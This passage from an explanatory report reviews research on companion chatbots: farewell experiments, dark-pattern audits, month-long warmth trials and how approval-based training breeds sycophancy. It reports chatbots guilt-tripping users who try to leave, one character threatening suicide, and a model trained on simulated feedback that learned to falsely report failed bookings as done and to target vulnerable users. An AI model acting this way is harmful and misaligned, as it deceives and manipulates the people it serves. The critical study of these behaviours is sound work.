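After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then used mediation analysis to check whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer.

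Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" hook. Anger was linked to more messages and words for all five tactics, but not to more time, which is consistent with people sending a quick protest and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The needy message "I exist solely for you" seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would write next, which may be why it had so little effect.

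This is weaker evidence than the difference in minutes and messages, because people were randomly assigned a reply but their feelings about it were not. They also gave their ratings after the conversation, so someone who had stayed might have concluded that they must have been curious. In a second experiment with the same hook, curiosity accounted for only roughly 6 or 7 extra seconds and 0.3 of a message, far less than the hook's total effect in the first experiment.

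The second experiment gives more convincing evidence about enjoyment. People rated how much they expected to enjoy continuing at around 57 on a 100-point scale, whether Jessie had used the hook or said a normal goodbye. So the hook didn't keep people by making the conversation seem more fun, although many may have been enjoying it already.

Many people also wrote back out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative message. The answer was polite in 42.8 per cent, curious in 30.5 per cent and an objection in 14.8 per cent. More than half of the replies to "I exist solely for you" were polite. One person assured the chatbot, Jessie, that it had been "more than enough", while another told it that it was about to stop existing. Some people stayed polite even when Jessie described grabbing them by the arm, and one offered to come back after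 eight that evening.

In 75.4 per cent of these conversations, people repeated that they were leaving, so much of what the researchers count as engagement is people trying to leave a second time. A company gains little from that, but it is good evidence of pressure, because people who had already said goodbye felt they had to say it again. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they felt obliged to be polite, so they don't know how much of the extra time came from politeness.

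### Longer chats and annoyed customers

The second experiment mainly tested whether people need to know a chatbot for a while before such replies work. In it, 1,160 US adults chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes, then got the "one more thing" hook or a normal goodbye. The hook worked equally well after short and long chats. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that no one should therefore feel immune. The result shows that the hook works without any real bond, but a ten-minute difference can't show what effect months of daily conversation would have.

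These tactics might still hurt a company if they annoy its customers. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one short exchange from an invented app called Companiona and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, and 70 after it said "I exist solely for you". People were also much more inclined to warn others about the app after these last two replies. The "one more thing" hook, which had held people longest, made no clear difference to either rating, so it did not seem to hurt the company.

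These participants had never used the app, and saying they would quit an imaginary product isn't the same as deleting a companion, so the test may overstate how likely users are to leave. It could also understate this, because it can't measure the annoyance that builds up when an app uses the hook every night.

De Freitas told Karpas in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are bad at noticing manipulation when it plays on their fear of missing out. His own data only partly support this. Participants rated the fear-of-missing-out hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but didn't seem to hold it against the company.

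According to Harvard VPAL, the researchers also found that people who suspected manipulative intent were less likely to stay out of curiosity. That would be a reason to teach people about the tactic, but awareness may offer only limited protection. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users recognised a manipulative design and said it influenced them anyway.

Most users know they are talking to software, so the regular reminders that many proposed laws would require probably have even less effect. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, told Karpas that this knowledge doesn't change how people respond. Participants were polite to Jessie even though the researchers had told them it was an AI.

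### Farewells as a dark pattern

Designers call tricks like these dark patterns. The term first became common for tricks on websites and apps, such as a "subscribe" button that fills half the screen when the only way to refuse is a tiny X. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) adopts a widely used definition that covers any interface that arranges choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended this.

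Dark patterns in chatbots can appear in the conversation as well as the buttons. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 that could apply to chatbots, including ways of extracting data or money and of creating a false sense of intimacy. The list was compiled from earlier research, so it doesn't show how common each pattern is. *AI Watchdog* mentions a test called DarkBench that found dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models. But researchers choose the prompts in such tests, so the rate could be very different in everyday use.

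In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues looked for dark patterns in five popular companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu). One researcher followed a script in each app, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and others labelled the recordings. They found 276 dark patterns, many of them about money. Paradot told the user that it was creating memories, then asked for payment when the user tried to view them. Replika showed the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion seemed pleased when the user bought things for it.

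The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi begged the user to stay and said it "would miss you deeply". Linky and Replika asked why. HiWaifu's character walked away with a slightly reproachful message, and Paradot sent only a picture of a character with a blank expression.

This is the nearest thing to an independent replication of De Freitas's audit, but it is small. The researchers report only one response from each app, and only Replika appears in both audits. Deleting an app is also more drastic than logging off for the night, so it would be less strange for a companion to ask why. Rauh and colleagues suspect that such farewells influence users considerably, partly because people in Kirk and colleagues' trial found it harder to part from a warmer chatbot.

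### Farewells in real relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report what companions wrote to people who were in relationships with them. The participants were apparently the same 16 young adults as in the researchers' other study. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When a man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He then asked what was worrying it.

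In the most serious case, a woman tried to break up with a jealous character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her. She left anyway, and says she is now scared to try another AI relationship. The industry may have lost a customer because of the threat, as the results of the experiment with the invented app would suggest.

Another woman's experience shows more clearly how pressure from a chatbot can make money for the company behind it. Her AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

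Chen and Hiniker call such cases "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to build and look after relationships. They conclude that companies design companions to keep users. Their interviews and excerpts are good evidence of how some companions behave and how that behavior feels to users, but can't show what the designers intended.

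### Where the clingy replies come from

A company could have told its chatbot to discourage people from leaving, or trained it on whatever kept users online. The model could also have learned to do this from novels and online chats, in which people often plead with each other to stay. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open which of these happened.

Role-play probably explains some of the replies. The character that threatened suicide was created by another user and modelled on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The researchers chose popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI for the audit, and grabbing someone's arm is a typical stage direction in role-play. Some people also look for possessive partners, and Linky has a category of them.

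Other replies may come from the way an app talks throughout a conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate*, which analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversations, found that Replika consistently asked questions when users were vulnerable. If Replika asks questions most of the time, it will also ask them after a goodbye. De Freitas and his colleagues could have checked this by counting how often each app used the same kinds of reply earlier in the conversation. A sharp increase after the goodbye would suggest that the app was responding to it.

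Flourish produced none of these replies, which shows that a company can avoid them. It doesn't show that the other companies chose them, because Flourish has a different purpose and may use different models and instructions. The large gap between PolyBuzz and Chai doesn't show a deliberate choice either, for similar reasons. Researchers could learn more by giving one character the same instructions on several models, then changing only the instructions.

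Some of these replies are manipulative. "I exist solely for you" pressures the user by claiming a need that nobody has shown the software to have. "I want to say one more thing" is fairly innocent unless the chatbot has nothing more to say, in which case it is deceptive. "You're leaving already?" seems too mild to count as manipulation unless the chatbot keeps pressing after the user repeats the goodbye. A company that knows about these replies and leaves them in place is responsible for them, even if it did not plan them.

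### What the apps' own logs could show

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the participants were paid strangers rather than people who love their companion. They had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most, so it isn't surprising that guilt didn't make them stay. Attached users might react differently. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that chatbots can exploit attachment and guilt to retain people, and some Replika users feel responsible for their companion's feelings.

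Attachment could also weaken the effect. Someone who says goodnight to the same companion every evening may find its protests sweet, answer "see you tomorrow" and go to bed. People's past relationships probably matter too. After the first experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's farewell reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

The companies could investigate this with their own logs. They would have to find real goodbyes, classify the app's replies, and check how long people stayed and whether they came back the next day or deleted the app. Simply comparing clingy replies with plain ones would be misleading, though, because an app may write clingier farewells to people in the middle of a romantic scene, who would have stayed longer anyway. To avoid this, a company could replace clingy replies with a plain goodbye for a random half of its users.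 It would also need to ask people whether they were glad they had stayed, since logs don't show whether someone enjoyed an extra ten minutes or lost sleep over it.

Even that experiment would show only the effects of the replies. To learn why the app sends them, outsiders would need the developers' instructions to the chatbot and the results of any tests they ran on different farewells. If a company had compared several farewells and chosen the one that kept people chatting longest, that would be strong evidence that the effect was intended. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 orders could reveal such records.

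## Randomised trials with people over several weeks

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, which is too short for most bonds to form. A few teams have randomly assigned people to chat regularly with different chatbots, or to do another activity, for weeks. These trials show that a warmer chatbot makes people somewhat more attached within a month, but they give little evidence that warmth makes people more or less lonely.

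### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 US adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers gave each person one of three versions: text only, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also gave each person one of three tasks: talking about anything, discussing a daily personal question, such as what they were most grateful for, or discussing a daily impersonal question, such as how history has shaped technology. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

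Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it, and problematic use meant compulsive use that damaged other parts of life.

The differences between versions were small. After adjustment for how long people chatted, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale. On a five-point scale, they were also less emotionally dependent, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent.

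The trial can't isolate the effect of a voice, because the text and voice versions of the chatbot also differed in what they said. A language model classified 47 per cent of the text version's messages as empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one.

Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison, because the version people were given affected how long they chatted. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.2. At six minutes a day, the adjustment compares typical users of the engaging voice with text users who were keener than most, so the two groups are no longer alike even though the versions were assigned at random.

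A larger difference appeared in an exploratory analysis. Voice users got either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice, and those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. Fang and colleagues list this among the characteristics they didn't control, although they assigned the voices at random. The result deserves a proper test, but it could easily be a fluke because they examined so many characteristics.

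Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, 61 per cent did not finish or did not meet the requirements, for instance because they skipped three days in a row. The nine groups ended up similar in size, but people may have left them for different reasons. People who found the daily chats dull or upsetting were probably more likely to drop out.

### Why the result about heavy users isn't a randomised one

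The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. For each standard deviation of extra daily time, loneliness was 0.03 points higher, socialising 0.05 points lower (on a scale from 0 to 5) and dependence 0.10 points higher.

People were randomly assigned a chatbot version and a task, but they chose how long to chat beyond the five minutes. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and one person averaged nearly 28. Heavy users may therefore have differed from the others in ways that also affected their loneliness. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more.

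Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start. This helps, but it can't account for events during the month, such as a break-up, that might make someone both feel lonelier and use the chatbot more.

Phang and colleagues found that the people who were least sociable at the start tended to socialise a little more by the end, while the most sociable people socialised less. This is probably regression to the mean, in which people with an unusually high or low score tend to score closer to the average the next time, whatever they do in between. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would need to randomise the amount of use, for example by limiting some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

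### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely, by altering the calculations inside Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A company can also give a chatbot written instructions to be warm or distant, but users can often get it to stop following them.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. The researchers put together thousands of examples, each with two possible replies, one that invited a bond and one that kept its distance. They used these examples to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's numbers at one layer makes inviting replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely.

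The calculation is *h* + *λv*, where *h* is the model's own list of numbers, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* sets the strength. When *λ* is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +0.5 the researchers add half the vector, at +1 they add all of it, and at −1 they subtract all of it. Varying the strength let them test whether twice the warmth has twice the effect.

They first checked the dial with 297 people, who rated the chatbot as more relationship-seeking the further the dial was turned up, but hardly less coherent. The dial's effect was also hard to override. When simulated users demanded a different manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that had only written instructions moved by about 4 points.

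However, turning up the dial also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37 per cent at −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. The main trials only used settings between −1 and +1, but the warmer chatbots in them probably still agreed with people more. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore be effects of flattery.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with the dial at about +0.28. They had a language model score one reply to each of 100 prompts, so the trend describes the style of single replies, not how a chatbot behaves over weeks.

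### What a month of warmth changed

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent stayed to the end, a much higher rate than in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five dial settings, either emotional or political topics, and a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

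The table compares the warm settings (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
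| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend and not a tool | +14.5 |
| Believing that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

The gap in appeal between the warm and cold chatbots shrank because people found the warm ones less engaging, by 0.17 points a session, and the cold ones more engaging, by 0.19. So slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like a chatbot they had found dull at first.

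Appeal, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (around +0.5). They were lower at +1, where the chatbot displayed more emotion and made more claims about its own life. A company therefore wouldn't need an extreme chatbot to encourage attachment, and the median model of 2025 was already more than halfway to the most effective setting.

Memory of past chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. People did notice the feature, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. The result is surprising because some users say that a shared history is central to the relationship, but four weeks of short chats may be too little to build much of one. Warm chatbots also seemed to remember more than cold ones, even when they had no memory of past chats.

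The subject of conversation mattered at least as much as warmth for some outcomes. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the chatbot than those who debated politics, and 7.5 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. The OpenAI and MIT trial found slightly less dependence among people who discussed personal topics, but it compared them with people who chose their own topics. Its scale also measured craving, which is narrower than reliance as Kirk and colleagues use the term.

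A single session had no clear effect on people's intentions a month later, whether the chatbot was warm or cold. This suggests that repeated contact matters, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

Warm chatbots did not improve psychosocial health more than cold ones did. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but a small average effect of warmth over a month. But the comparison would miss any benefit or harm that warm and cold chatbots had in common.

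Those who talked about emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political group had improved relative to people who had only one session, while the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere. That's possible, but it would mean that debating UK policy with a chatbot improves people's emotional health. The gap seems at least as likely to come from differences between the people in the two trials.

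### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish enjoying an experience ("liking") from being driven to seek it ("wanting"). The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues think something similar began in their trial, because warm chatbots became less appealing while people grew sadder about the conversations ending.

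The measures only partly support this. People's liking for the warm chatbots fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over 20 sessions, and at the end they still found them more engaging than the cold ones.

The measure of wanting, the weekly question about sadness, is even weaker. People can be sad that something is ending without craving more of it, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting, but it is only participants' prediction of their own behaviour. Because the researchers set the timetable, they couldn't observe whether anyone would open the chatbot unprompted.

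Participants did have one free choice at the end of the study. They could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent said goodbye. Those who did were sadder about the conversations ending, so the choice seems to reflect attachment to some extent. But people with warm chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Some people may have said goodbye just to be polite, as many did with Jessie in the farewell experiment.

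When Kirk and colleagues looked at individual participants, they found that 23.0 per cent grew sadder about the endings while liking the chatbot less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. But they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, however slightly. Sadness rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 per cent of people would show both by chance. The actual figure is lower, so sadness and liking mostly rose or fell together.

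Warm chatbots produced this pattern more often than cold ones, in about one extra person for every 23 users. Because people were assigned to the chatbots at random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the chatbot. The paper calls the figure a "number needed to harm", but the trial did not show that these people came to harm.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came closer to measuring wanting. It randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who replied said they had carried on, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players. Most people who try Replika because a researcher asked them to can easily stop, but it also has devoted users, so its effect seems to depend heavily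 on who uses it and why.

### Relief after a session, no gain after a month

Short experiments are more encouraging about loneliness. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, a chatbot posing as a person, a real person, YouTube or only their own thoughts, and measured their loneliness before and after. They excluded 305 of the 601 participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but report that the results held with those participants included.

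According to the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), the chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than YouTube did. People had expected it to help less. In another, week-long study, participants felt less lonely after each use. The researchers think this is mainly because the chatbot made people feel heard.

The longer trials found less. Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot users were no less lonely after three weeks than the people who had played word games. But each group had fewer than 80 people, so the trial would probably have detected only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The chatbot users reported wanting company more after one and two weeks, though not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions covered only whether someone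 wanted company, support or a person to talk to at that moment, so the answers could equally mean that the chats had left users unsatisfied.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. But their scores on a questionnaire about their social lives were no better than anyone else's. They may have noticed an improvement that the questionnaire didn't detect, or given too much credit to a chatbot they liked.

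In a larger trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student, chat with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who wrote in a journal.

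Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and they can't really support a chatbot. But the students' partners differed from Sam in other ways. De Freitas points out that the pairs had briefly met face to face, and that it isn't clear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. A fellow student might also become a friend to have lunch with, so the trial may show the value of meeting someone new on campus more than the value of texting.

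People can feel less lonely after every chatbot session and still be no less lonely after a month, because the questionnaires measure different things. Straight after a chat, researchers ask people how lonely they feel now. In the longer trials, they ask, for example, how often people lack companionship or feel that there is no one they can turn to, and that doesn't have to change when a chatbot cheers someone up for the evening.

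Suppose a man's loneliness is usually 60 out of 100, and a chat each evening lowers it to 50 for an hour before it returns to 60. Each chat helps, but his average over 16 waking hours falls by less than one point, and he would report the same loneliness in a survey at the end of the month as at the start. The relief would build up only if the chats changed something that lasts, such as his confidence in talking to people.

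The relief may also wear off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood was 2.5 points out of 100 higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whichever version they had. If chatbots ease loneliness by making people feel heard, they should ease it less as that feeling fades.

De Freitas cites a six-week study that did find a benefit. College students who used a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being than students who weren't given the app. A companion designed for wellness might teach habits that last after the conversation ends. But the students without the app had no new activity that they might expect to help them, so some of the benefit could come from hope or attention. Guingrich and Graziano's chatbot might also have looked better if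 their control group had done nothing instead of playing word games.

### The people these trials leave out

All these participants chatted because researchers had asked them to, often on topics they hadn't chosen. Phang and colleagues expect this to reduce emotional use, most of which is voluntary. Someone who opens an app after an argument is in a different state from someone completing a paid daily task.

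Few of the participants were already attached to a chatbot. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot, and after the first week the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. People who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent than the others, perhaps because they were more susceptible or had already formed the habit. The results are therefore a fair guide to the effects on ordinary adults who start talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day, but not on someone who has had an AI partner for two years.

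The researchers also protected participants in ways that most apps don't. Kirk and colleagues gave them a button to end a conversation and report harm, weekly educational material and a long explanation at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical problems. Even if none of the 1,996 came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 670 over a month. The delusions and suicides described in court filings and clinical notes are probably much rarer than that, so trials of this size can neither detect them nor rule them out.

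Four weeks may also be too short, and the year-long surveys of chatbot users did not assign anyone at random. A trial could recruit people who already use a companion every day and pay a random half of them to stop for a month or two. The most attached users would probably refuse to take part, and researchers would need to be ready to help anyone who became distressed by the separation.

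## Whether training on user approval teaches manipulation

In the trials, researchers decided how warm each chatbot would be, but much of a commercial chatbot's manner comes from training that partly rewards whatever people approve of. Simulations show that such training can teach a model to manipulate people. In real products, there is good evidence that it leads to flattery, but much weaker evidence that it leads to pressure or deception.

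### How approval becomes a habit

OpenAI outlines the training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company first trains a language model on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. The company then adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Some of the scores come from a preference model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one a person would prefer. Companies can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the chat. If people tend to approve of replies that flatter them, flattery scores well and becomes more common, even if nobody at the company wants or notices this. Guilt trips would spread in the same way if people approved of them.

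Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training has this effect. In the idealised case, training multiplies each reply's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* is how hard the company trains for high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose that raters choose a reply that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60 per cent of the time. The standard type of preference model then scores agreement about 0.41 points higher than correction (ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4)). If the chatbot originally agreed with 30 per cent of mistakes, gentle training (*β* = 1) raises this to 39 per cent, and harder training (*β* = 5) raises it to 76 per cent. A mild preference among raters can therefore give the chatbot a strong tendency to agree with mistakes. If raters mildly preferred corrections, the same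 training would make the chatbot less sycophantic.

Real preference models favour agreeing with a user's mistake on some questions and correcting it on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public preference models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The researchers also suspect that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages, because they share the mistake. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings would be riskier than training on ratings from paid strangers.

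### Models trained on simulated users

Training on user approval can reinforce much worse behaviour than agreeing with a wrong answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users and retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

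In one situation, users asked the chatbot to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. When users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to endorse extreme political opinions and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

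Encouraging someone who already wants to take drugs is an extreme form of sycophancy. The false booking and the one-sided advice are closer to manipulation, because they distort the information the user relies on to make a decision.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart by background information that described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the researchers removed this information.

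A company could easily miss this. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the retrained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

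The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so it is poor evidence of what the model intended, if it intended anything.

Language models played the users in the experiment, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The results therefore show what a model learns if such users exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. In the advice task, simulated users who took the harmful option then had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether manipulation would get worse. The behaviour wasn't limited to one model, though. The researchers found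 something similar in several of Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Less than six months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in a real product. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

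Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In small-scale tests, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update. User feedback had therefore favoured the sycophantic model both in training and in the tests that should have caught the problem. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

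OpenAI's account is probably the best public evidence that training on approval can make a widely used chatbot more sycophantic, because the company knew exactly what it had changed. But it had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the user ratings, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

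### What people approve of

Ratings of Claude suggest that people often approve of conversations that could mislead them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true whether the risk was to users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the distortion had happened. Approval was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when their actions or value judgements had been distorted. The researchers think this is because users whose actions or value judgements were distorted often expressed regret, whereas those who believed something false didn't know it. A company can therefore use ratings to find harm that users notice, but may also end up rewarding harm that goes unnoticed.

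High approval doesn't prove that anyone was misled. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a settled wish to defer, as when someone thinks it over and decides to let Claude word a difficult message. To find out, a company would have to ask the same people again weeks later. The ratings also can't show how users would have responded if Claude had instead helped them work out their own view.

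The researchers next tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, such as a direct verdict on a moral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the best reply from samples of different sizes. If the model favoured disempowering replies, it should have chosen them more often from larger samples.

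Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. The preference model sometimes chose one over an available alternative and did little to discourage them, but it didn't show the clear bias found in users' ratings. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which makes a small effect in either direction hard to detect.

Experiments give more direct evidence of what people prefer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human judgements. On Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a past quarrel of their own, and the chatbot either endorsed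 or disapproved of what they had done.

After one eight-turn conversation, people who used the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies as better and were more inclined to use it again, all reactions that a company would see in its ratings.

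In the other experiments, participants read a reply to an imagined dilemma. The reply's effect on their judgement didn't clearly depend on whether its tone was warm or machine-like, or on whether they thought a person had written it. A chatbot that seems cold can therefore still mislead people by agreeing with them.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving replies may account for some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels, and some of those who felt more in the right may have been correct. Cheng and colleagues mention dependence in their title, but they measured trust and intention to return after a single conversation.

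### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Sycophancy can mislead even people who weigh evidence carefully. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

Suppose a user is wondering whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out 50 per cent sure of each answer. In each round she tells the chatbot either that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and the more she believes an opinion, the more often she states it. The chatbot looks at two news headlines and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks the headline at random, while a sycophantic one gives her whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing a headline if necessary.

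In this example, a headline has a 60 per cent chance of being alarming if vaccines are dangerous and a 40 per cent chance if they are safe. She updates her odds that they are dangerous like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this headline if dangerous ÷ chance if safe)

An alarming headline multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. If she has seen two more alarming headlines than reassuring ones, her odds are 2.25 to 1, so she is 69 per cent sure. If the difference is twelve, she is over 99 per cent sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

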